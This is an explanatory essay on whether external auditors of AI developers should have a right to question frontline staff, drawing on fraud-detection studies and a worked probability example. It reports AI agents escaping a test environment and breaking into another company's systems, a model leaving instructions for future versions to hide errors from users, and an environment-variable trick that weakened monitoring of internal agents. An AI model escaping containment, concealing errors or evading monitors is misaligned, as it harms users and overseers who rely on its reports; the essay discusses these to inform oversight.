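# Whether outside auditors of AI developers should have a right to question ordinary staff

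## Who checks AI developers, and what access to staff means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI systems and publish claims about how safe those systems are. An external auditor is a person or body outside the company that checks these claims, or the company's conduct, against evidence and reports a conclusion. People disagree about how much access the auditor should have, and in particular whether it may question ordinary staff. Even after putting thousands of questions to a model, an auditor needs to ask the people who do the work whether anybody reads the warnings from the company's monitoring system, or who decided to cut a safety test short. But the company has trade secrets to protect, and an engineer who talks freely may reveal more than a document does. When OpenAI let in four groups of assessors in November 2026, in many cases it kept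 control over who was interviewed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Most outside evaluation so far has gone through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and get answers back (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This testing has been useful: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the British and American government institutes for AI testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But API testing examines only the model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which itself sells and performs such work, argues that the danger often lies as much in how a company handles a model, through its working rules, safeguards and habits, as in the model.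 Some of the riskiest use also happens where no customer sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) expected the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and conceded that outsiders had very little information about how companies used them there.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Both compared this access to an employee's. Anthropic says its assessors could watch training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. How much the comparison promises depends heavily on whether assessors can talk to staff, since an employee with a question can ask a colleague.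 Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said of staff, "they help you find your blind spots", in an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

### Four kinds of overseer

People use "auditor" loosely for several sorts of outsider whose powers have little in common.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can compel | To whom it reports |
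|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator or auditor | The company, by contract | Nothing beyond what the contract grants | The company, and the public as far as the contract allows |
| Government inspector | A public agency, under a statute | Entry and records, and in some industries answers from staff | The agency |
| Accident investigator | Usually a public body, after a particular event | Evidence about that event, where a statute says so | The public body, usually with a published report |
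| Parliamentary committee | A legislature, from among its members | In many countries, witnesses and papers | The legislature, mostly in public |

Nearly all the outsiders who have examined AI developers belong in the first row. OpenAI described the arrangement in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers all of them payment, which some decline. In return they may get early versions of a model, selected test results, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. OpenAI does not list interviews with staff among the things it offers. Even when a law requires an audit, the developer may still hire the auditor, as under Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit.

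Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and food production work under statutes, and the firms they inspect have no say in whether they come. But their powers have limits. For example, a state must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends to check its nuclear material, partly to protect industrial secrets.

Overseers of AI developers can have less power than their status or task suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported in April 2025 that institutes of this kind tested models under voluntary commitments by the developers. That arrangement is closer to a contracted evaluator's than to a bank examiner's. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates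 AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days on site investigating. They were doing an accident investigator's job, but they could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had no power to require that access.

Unlike the other three, committees are made up of politicians, who seldom have the time or training to read a company's logs. They rely on testimony, so most of what they can learn depends on who testifies.

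### Frontline staff

Frontline staff are the employees and contractors who train, test, monitor or run AI systems, as opposed to executives and company spokespeople. They fall into about half a dozen groups, and each would know things that are not in policy documents.

The researchers who run training see what a model does while it is still changing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's published finding that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A researcher on that run could presumably tell an auditor when somebody first noticed this and what the team did with the run in the meantime.

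Auditors could ask the staff who write and run safety tests how much time they get, since a safety framework can include a test without specifying its length. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to City AM, that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. Both accounts could be true, but readers had only the word of unnamed testers and the company. An auditor free to interview the testing team could have asked for the testing schedule.

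A developer's policy may say that staff review every serious monitoring alert. The people who handle the alerts know how many they open and which kinds they have learned to close without reading. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to examine whether an alert leads to escalation and review.

Engineers who operate the infrastructure know how the parts connect. METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack the company's internal monitoring. That person found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) caused the system to misclassify the traffic of internal AI agents, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The example supports interviewing engineers, because it shows how much depends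 on their knowledge. But the tester found the flaw by attacking the system, and interviews can't reveal a flaw that no employee has noticed.

Staff who handled an incident can explain how the company compiled its record of it. METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI how it had constructed the datasets they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had gaps. The staff who assembled the files would know what the first set left out and why.

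The last group, contractors who label data, is the easiest to forget. They rate a model's answers or mark harmful content, and would know how they handle cases that the written instructions do not cover. Many of them work for a different firm, so a right to question "employees" could exclude them.

### Degrees of access

Access to staff comes in degrees. From least to most, they run roughly as follows.

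Written questions sent through a company contact are the weakest form of access to staff. The auditor sends a list, the contact finds someone to answer it, and the auditor gets a written reply. The auditor may not learn who wrote the reply or what an earlier draft contained, and any follow-up question has to go through the contact again.

The next form of access is interviews with employees on a list the company has approved for substantive conversations with the auditor. The auditor can question people who do the work and follow up on odd answers, but it cannot tell how they differ from the employees left off the list.

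In the third degree of access, the auditor chooses which staff to question. To do that, it needs to know who works at the developer, so an organisation chart or the names on a test report are more valuable than they look.

In a private interview, no manager or company lawyer is present, and nobody tells the employer what was said. An auditor could be free to choose interviewees but unable to question them privately, or could hold private interviews only with people the company chose, so neither the third nor the fourth degree of access requires the other.

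Employee-initiated contact happens when an employee approaches an auditor who did not ask to see them. It matters because an auditor can only ask to see people it has a reason to see. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site assessors more in informal conversation than through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. Their chapter on challenges includes this among the ways a developer may lose control of sensitive information, though an auditor would count it as a benefit.

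The most extensive access lets auditors read internal messages. These show what staff told one another at the time, whereas an interview gives the auditor what someone remembers and is willing to tell an outsider. But employees who know that an auditor reads a channel may well write less in it.

Existing proposals categorise access slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues use "personnel access" to cover interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels, and list it alongside access to infrastructure and to documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the audit's conclusion than the last. At the first, the auditor receives an organisation chart and a list of key staff, and interviews them about governance and reporting lines. At the second, it interviews staff across safety, security, policy and product to learn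 how the company makes decisions in practice. At the third, it can interview all relevant personnel and has continuous access to internal communications on safety and security. The fourth adds interviews at short notice.

They also state that a first-level audit cannot find gaps between the documents and actual practice, while a second-level audit can in the areas it examines. The second level adds months of work, internal records and samples of training logs as well as interviews, so this difference does not show how much the interviews contribute. On access to staff, the levels mostly specify how many people the auditor can reach and leave open the terms on which it meets them.

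### The five parts of an access right

Those terms come down to five things, and a weakness in any of them can empty out the others.

Arrangements for access to staff differ first in who chooses the interviewees. The company may choose them, the auditor may choose them, or the auditor may propose names and the company decide, as with Apollo Research at OpenAI. A company's internal auditors, by contrast, are expected to have unrestricted access to personnel. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) attributes this expectation to the Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's standards. The difference is partly because internal auditors are employees and so pose less of a confidentiality problem, but outside auditors may still need the same access to reach a sound conclusion.

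The second question is who is present at the interview. Representatives of the inspected state may accompany IAEA inspectors, and Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access for embedded assessors too, to protect intellectual property. Unless someone arranges otherwise, an escort who keeps an assessor away from off-limits servers will also hear the assessor's interviews with staff.

The third part is what the auditor may publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the assessor and give the developer a narrow right to have information removed from the report. Interviews add a difficulty, because a spoken remark has no document behind it. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI responded to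 this in November 2026 by allowing Apollo to publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally states that it is true or there is independent proof.

The fourth issue is how the employee is protected. The law sometimes treats a report of wrongdoing or danger as a protected disclosure, which means the employer may not punish the employee for making it. An answer to an auditor's question may not qualify, and an employee who doubts that it does has good reason to stay vague. Brundage and colleagues call for protected whistleblowing channels at the highest levels of assurance, and for bounties for staff who disclose hidden computing power.

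The fifth part is what happens after a refusal. Declining an interview may amount to a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps the auditor from evidence it needs to reach a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues ask only that the developer have a specific reason for refusing and share it with the assessor. The auditor may also disclose the refusal publicly, as Transluce commits to doing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for every request that OpenAI declines. Brundage and colleagues go further and borrow from financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot get the evidence may have to qualify its opinion or withhold one. They argue that the auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company refuses without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. None of these measures can compel an employee to attend an interview. For that, the auditor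 needs a legal power to summon, which a contract with the company does not provide.

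## The reasoning for and against a guaranteed right to question staff

People who want auditors to have a right to question staff usually claim that interviews with staff help an auditor, that the auditor must choose whom it interviews, and that the law must guarantee the right. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. A company may welcome interviews but want to pick the interviewees, and an auditor may want to choose them but think a good contract is enough to secure that choice.

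Hardly anyone disputes that interviews are useful. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR said independent investigators would need to interview staff, run the models involved and read complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI offers its assessors "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". People disagree more about how much interviews add to documents and tests, which depends on how much of what staff know reaches the managers who speak for the company.

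### What staff know and managers may not

Employees often keep bad news from their superiors. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that strong forces in many organisations lead employees to collectively withhold information about potential problems. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute this to two common beliefs, that speaking up will bring trouble and that it won't change anything. They cite an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at times felt unable to raise a concern.

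*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found that employees most often stayed silent because they feared getting a bad name and damaging relationships they valued. But the study had only 40 interviewees, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, and it concerned what people tell their bosses. Employees might find an outsider easier to talk to, because she has no say in their promotion, or harder, because talking to her might breach a confidentiality agreement. So this research is a good reason to think that management's account will be incomplete, but a weaker reason to think that employees would tell an auditor what it leaves out.

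Managers may also know about a problem and hide it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) uses a model of a three-level organisation to explain how this can happen. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who cannot see the faults. The owner wants to pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. If the engineer gets only a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns what he knows. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the extra pay. In this simple case, the engineer's report becomes worthless to the owner.

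Tirole thought that most of these secret rewards were favours rather than money. For example, workers spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and he covers for them. The longer people work together, the easier such arrangements are to maintain. Tirole concluded that people at the top of an organisation should rely less on those in the middle for information and more on direct checks, including independent auditors.

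For an AI developer, the owner in the model would be the public or a regulator, the engineer a manager, and the worker a frontline employee. The model is a good argument for going around managers but a weaker one for interviews, because the worker gains from the cover-up and so would presumably lie to an auditor as well. If an employee and her manager both want to skip a test to meet a launch date, an auditor would learn more from the logs than from interviewing either of them. Interviews help most when staff know about a shortcut but did not want it, or never thought of it as something to hide.

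An auditor can collude with the company too. Tirole's examples of collusion include audits that side with the firm, and he remarks that a special police force to check the police does not solve everything. He liked consultants partly because they don't stay long. Assessors who stay for months and hope to be invited back have more to lose by annoying the company.

A developer could also use internal remedies. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can, under some conditions, prevent them from colluding with the workers below them. A developer could try this without admitting outsiders, who would then have to take its word that the change had worked.

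Managers sometimes can't tell an auditor about a problem because they don't know about it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not looking. Managers may also be uninformed for a more innocent reason. According to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, those with little authority and short-term targets have little time for conversations about change and may avoid asking employees for ideas. In either case, a manager could answer an auditor's questions honestly and still provide no useful information.

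Documents may also fail to show what happened, because many of them describe what the company intends. For example, a procedure may require a safety check before each stage of training. An engineer would know if she had run only half the check because another team needed the computers, but the form for that stage might still be marked complete.

Interviews also let an auditor compare accounts. If two engineers give different dates for a check they haven't discussed with each other, the auditor knows to look up the date. If the company picks the interviewees, it can prepare them together, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

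The choice of interviewees matters most when an auditor is investigating the company's conduct. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can hide its reasoning will learn more from the model than from the staff. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has 60 staff working on a model, and 6 of them know that a colleague skipped a safety check. An auditor has time for 10 interviews. If it picks the ten at random, the probability that it meets at least one of the six is

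$$1-\frac{\binom{54}{10}}{\binom{60}{10}}\approx 0.68$$

The fraction is the probability that all ten interviewees come from the 54 people who know nothing about it.

Of course, an employee who knows may not tell. Suppose that each of the six, if interviewed, would speak up with probability one half, whatever the others do. An auditor who meets *k* of them then hears nothing with probability (1/2)<sup>k</sup>. Averaging over the possible values of *k*, the probability of detection falls to

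$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{6}\frac{\binom{6}{k}\binom{54}{10-k}}{\binom{60}{10}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}\approx 0.41$$

If the auditor can interview only people on a pre-approved list that omits all six, the probability is 0%, no matter how many interviews the auditor holds or how honest the interviewees are.

Now suppose that the auditor interviews nobody, but that each of the six would approach it unasked with probability 10%. The probability that at least one of them does is

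$$1-(1-0.1)^{6}\approx 0.47$$

A 10% willingness to come forward produces more expected disclosures than a 50% willingness to answer, because ten interviews among 60 people reach only one of the six on average, while all six can approach the auditor.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the two middling figures.

| Change to the example | Detection by ten interviews | Detection by unasked approaches |
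|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 47% |
| Only two people know | 16% | 19% |
| Staff are half as willing to speak | 23% | 26% |
| The six all speak or all stay silent | 34% | 10% |
| The auditor draws its ten from a team of 20 that includes the six | 84% | 47% |

People who share a secret often share a manager, and if one threat can silence all six, employee-initiated contact loses most of its advantage (fourth row). Random selection is a poor method for an auditor that knows anything about the company, because an auditor that can find out which team runs the check and interview people from that team does about twice as well as one that selects at random (last row).

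The 0% for the pre-approved list is also an assumption. If the company chose the ten people at random, its list would do as well as the auditor's own random choice. A list of ten that included just one of the six would do better, at 50%, as long as the auditor interviewed everyone on it. But companies are unlikely to choose at random. A company might name its team leaders and staff used to dealing with outsiders, and so leave out the people who know, without meaning to hide anything. The auditor can't tell from the list whether this has happened.

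That is the best argument for letting the auditor choose whom to question. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar point about evaluation in general, that outside evaluators have legitimacy partly because they independently choose which risks to examine. NPR reported that OpenAI responded to critics of its list by saying assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on it. If the company agrees, this helps an assessor who already has a name or a team in mind, but it helps less when the assessor has no idea that anybody skipped a check.

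The example leaves out the possibility that a log records whether the check ran, in which case the auditor may not need an interview. It also leaves out mistaken accusations, which matter for one of the objections below.

### Objections

Companies object most strongly over trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A person with knowledge of past dealings added that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Evaluators are also small organisations that attackers may find easier to break into than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally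 exposed. It said the consequences were limited, but counted both incidents as near-misses.

METR has since spent more on security. Its rules already barred staff from using non-public information to comment on developers, and it trains new employees in confidentiality one to one, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Developers can also take precautions. When METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, both researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

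Such precautions protect files better than conversations, because an assessor remembers what she hears. But limiting her to a pre-approved list of staff may not protect conversations either, since the people on the list also know secrets. The list would help if the company had briefed those people on what to leave out, but it could brief the rest of its staff too.

Some precautions interfere with interviews much more than others. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe assessors at work, and barring an assessor at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer would make a private interview impossible. The bar on working for two developers would not affect interviews, though it would make evaluators harder to find where few are qualified. METR, for example, has run pilot projects with five large AI developers.

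Another objection is that testimony is unreliable. Staff forget, hold grudges, and see only part of what goes on. Suppose, in the example, that each person who doesn't know of a skipped check has a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting one. Then ten interviews would produce at least one false report about 40% of the time even if nobody had skipped anything. If somebody had, the auditor would hear at least one report, true or false, about 64% of the time. Hearing a report would therefore multiply the odds that the check was skipped by only about 1.6.

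The reply is that an auditor should use what staff say to decide where to look, and then check it. If an employee gives the date of a run, for example, the auditor can easily compare the account with that day's log. The need to check justifies rules about what an auditor may publish based on an interview, but not limits on whom the auditor may interview, because interviewing fewer people leaves fewer accounts to compare.

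Interviews also take time from people who would otherwise be doing safety work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for putting "substantial effort" into the process. But ten one-hour interviews would take only about 0.4% of the hours that 60 people work in a 40-hour week, not counting preparation and follow-up questions. The burden is heavier when everyone needs the same two experts, especially just after an incident, when they may be busy containing it. An agreed limit on hours would help. A free choice of interviewees might also help, because with a short pre-approved list the same people have to answer every question.

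The most serious objection to the right is the risk to employees. An engineer who answers an auditor's question may reveal something her employer considers confidential, or admit that she helped skip the check. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whoever is right, an employee who read about the dismissals might well decide to say as little as possible.

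In the example, if fear cut the willingness to speak in an interview from 50% to 10%, ten random interviews would detect the skipped check only about 10% of the time, so the auditor would gain little from a free choice of interviewees. If the right belongs only to the auditor, each employee has to guess what she may say, whereas people on a pre-approved list at least know they may talk. This is an argument for giving everyone the same permission, in writing, before the auditor arrives.

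Some staff may also talk less freely to one another if any of them could be interviewed. An engineer might stop sharing doubts about a test with the team, or a manager might tell fewer people about a decision. Telling fewer people would undo part of the benefit of the right. If a cautious company let only two people know about the skipped check instead of six, the chance of detecting it through ten random interviews would fall from 41% to 16%.

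The size of this effect is hard to predict. It would probably be smaller for interviews than for an auditor reading internal messages, since interviewees can decide what to pass on. Auditors could reduce it further by reporting practices without naming the people who described them. The research on silence also suggests that many employees already keep their doubts from their managers, so there may be less candour to lose than the objection assumes.

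### Whether the law must guarantee the right

The last objection is that companies may stop inviting auditors if the terms are too demanding. This worry is reasonable while audits are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can hire another, or nobody. METR and Redwood accepted strict terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI: an escort on site, access to only some technical staff, and a public report that gave only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact that report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. If they had insisted on choosing every interviewee, they might have got no access.

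But this objection applies mainly to auditors demanding the right one contract at a time. It is much weaker against a law that covers all large developers, since none of them could avoid the interviews by choosing an auditor that didn't demand them, and none would face a burden that its rivals escaped.

A contract can let the auditor choose its interviewees just as a law can, and the parties can revise it as they learn what works. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A law written now might lock in the wrong details. It might also make interviews worse if companies responded by having lawyers coach staff beforehand. METR thanked company staff for working with it on a process that had "no established template", and a law can't easily compel that kind of help.

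Contracts are unreliable because they depend on the company's continued goodwill. Reuters' account of the negotiations over publication shows how quickly terms can change. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, and one said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The change seems to have favoured the evaluators, but further private talks could make the terms worse just as quickly.

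NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and the companies they assess, in the absence of uniform rules. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the evaluators' future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, since it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

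RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of large AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent checks but does not specify exactly how they should work. The article also reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models, and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies. Meeting those demands would strengthen auditors' position but would not by itself settle whom they may interview or what happens to an employee who answers.

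These arguments don't prove that a law is necessary. The case for legislation would be weaker if several developers signed contracts that let auditors choose whom to interview, and kept to them when the findings were embarrassing. The case is strongest for developers with something to hide, because they are the least likely to sign such a contract and the most likely to end it early.

A law could also guarantee auditors access to staff without giving them the power to summon anyone. It could let the auditor pick names from a full staff list, let each employee decline, and forbid the company to ask who had accepted. The company could then no longer stop the auditor from contacting the six people in the example, but at least one of them would still have to be willing to talk.

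## What studies and inquiries in other industries found

The best test of a right to question staff would compare audits in which the auditor chose its interviewees with similar audits in which the company did. Research on corporate fraud is closely related but doesn't make that comparison. Researchers have counted who exposes frauds, tested whether companies reply to people who report wrongdoing, and examined which companies later went to court. Their results bear on how often staff tell anyone what they know and why outsiders with access to a company still miss things.

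### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposes large frauds. They began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept US companies with assets of at least $750 million and dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. After some smaller exclusions, 216 alleged frauds remained, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. They then excluded cases that the company's own leadership had exposed, which left 152.

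| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the share exposed by journalists rose to 24% and the share exposed by auditors fell to 7%.

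Deciding who first exposed a fraud takes judgement. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because they were looking for whoever started the events that brought the fraud to light. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they picked, so they probably chose the right events. They could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst, so the 17% credited to employees may be too low.

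A newer and much broader survey found that employees play a larger role in exposing fraud. In 2025, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case each had recently investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) uses 2,402 answers, from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits exposed only about 2%, although outside firms audited the financial statements of 83% of the organisations.

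Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. Customers and suppliers supplied most of the other tips. Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition of the study since 1996.

The two studies cover different kinds of wrongdoing. Most of ACFE's cases involve someone stealing from the organisation, which then has good reason to want to know. Dyck and colleagues studied companies accused of misleading their investors, where senior managers may have something to hide. A developer that cuts a safety test short and tells the public otherwise is more like these companies, so the lower figure, 17%, is the better guide to how often its employees would be the first to expose the deception.

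ACFE's sample probably makes external auditors look worse than they are. Only 2% of the respondents were external auditors, while 22% were internal auditors and 59% worked as examiners inside a single organisation. Examiners describe the cases that reach them, which may not include problems that an outside auditor found and the company quietly corrected. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their data, which omit frauds that were caught before they became public and frauds that were never caught.

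Neither study shows what an auditor would learn by interviewing staff. A tip comes from someone who has already decided to speak and often knows what she wants to report, whereas an interviewee may know nothing or may prefer to keep what she knows to herself. The two ways of learning about a fraud are also hard to separate in the data. If a bookkeeper admitted a fraud when an auditor questioned her, a researcher would probably credit the auditor with finding it.

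Employees also outnumber auditors by hundreds or thousands to one at a large company, so as a group they can expose more frauds even if hardly any of them knows about one. The statistics are therefore more direct evidence for employee-initiated contact than for interviews. The same was true of the worked example, in which six out of 60 people knew about the skipped check.

ACFE's data also give auditors some reason to look beyond managers. Managers made up 41% of fraud perpetrators, and owners or executives another 16%. Yet employees who reported a fraud without using a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%). An auditor who hears only from supervisors relies on them to pass on such reports, including any about themselves.

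Groups are a harder problem. Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. As in Tirole's model, everyone involved has a reason to lie, so an auditor would do better to interview colleagues who worked near the group but were not part of it.

### What makes employees come forward

Employees learn about wrongdoing with little effort because they come across it in their work. Dyck and colleagues give the example of Northeast Utilities, where an employee could run into misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. A short seller, by contrast, has to search financial reports without knowing whether there is anything to find.

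One study estimated that people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. The effect disappeared when the study gave more weight to the largest cases. One explanation is that outsiders will do the work of investigating when enough money or attention is at stake. Journalists and investors may well uncover a spectacular failure at an AI developer without help, but a skipped check that has not yet hurt anyone would probably interest few people outside the company.

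Employees' knowledge of a fraud is of little use if they have too much to lose by reporting it. In 45% of the fraud cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Employees exposed only about 26 cases in all, and the allegations of retaliation are their own accounts. Still, those who stayed silent presumably expected to fare no better.

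Rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample, but only 14% of the frauds in other industries. They found no sign that the protection for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect.

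That result suggests that a ban on retaliation may not be enough to get staff to talk to auditors. But it comes from only a couple of years of data after the law changed, so the study could easily have missed a slow effect. Exposing an employer to the public is also a much larger step than answering an auditor's question. An employee who would almost certainly refuse to do the first might still do the second if she had written permission.

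### Why auditors with inside access miss so much

The low figures for auditors are a problem for supporters of a right to question staff. Dyck and colleagues traced the source of the information in each case and found that employees and auditors were the only two groups that relied mostly on private information from inside the company. Even with that access, auditors exposed only about one fraud in ten.

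One reason is that auditors did not regard finding fraud as their job. Dyck and colleagues quote the chief executive of a large accounting firm as saying that an audit attests to the accuracy of financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". An auditor who works this way may spend weeks at the company without asking an accounts clerk whether the invoices are real.

Auditors also had little to gain by speaking up. Of those who exposed a fraud, 50% lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards. The rate was about 15% for auditors of fraudulent companies who did not expose the fraud, and the usual rate among large companies was 5%. The 50% figure comes from only about 16 cases, but it is far above the other two rates. Keeping quiet did not necessarily harm an auditor's career either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen promoted a partner after the SEC had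 suspended him for improper conduct in the audit of Waste Management.

In October 2002 the American auditing profession approved a standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. At about the same time, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended the practice of letting management appoint the auditor. Auditors' share of the frauds exposed rose from 6% before these reforms to 24% after them. Dyck and colleagues consider this consistent with the new standard, but the Act or the recent collapses of Enron and WorldCom could also have made auditors more careful.

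Whatever its causes, the rise is encouraging for supporters of outside auditing. The group already had inside access, so what the auditors were told to look for and whom they had to please apparently mattered a great deal. An assessor who could interview anyone at an AI developer, but whose contract covered only the model's behaviour, might have no reason to ask whether staff had skipped a check.

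Timing may matter too. ACFE compared organisations with and without various safeguards against fraud, and surprise audits were among the four associated with the largest reductions in both losses and the duration of fraud. The median loss and median duration were each about 50% lower in organisations that used surprise audits, though fewer than half did. These organisations probably take fraud more seriously in other ways too, so the audits may explain only part of the difference. Still, people who don't know when an auditor is coming have less time to tidy the files or agree on a story. The same reasoning supports interviews at short notice, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for their highest level of assurance.

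### Whether companies listen to reports

Most large companies run a hotline where employees can report misconduct by telephone, email or web form. US law requires listed companies to accept anonymous reports about accounting. A company that objects to outside interviews can argue that its staff already have a way to raise concerns. If these hotlines worked well, an auditor would have less need to talk to staff, because management would already know what the staff knew.

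In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested company hotlines by sending four inquiries to nearly all of a random sample of 250 large US companies. One asked whether a city council member who might later vote on the company's plans could use its car park for his child's school. Another described a department that was holding back invoices, and the other two concerned harassment and discrimination. Soltes wrote each inquiry as a request for guidance, so that the company would have a reason to reply, and gave the company two weeks to respond.

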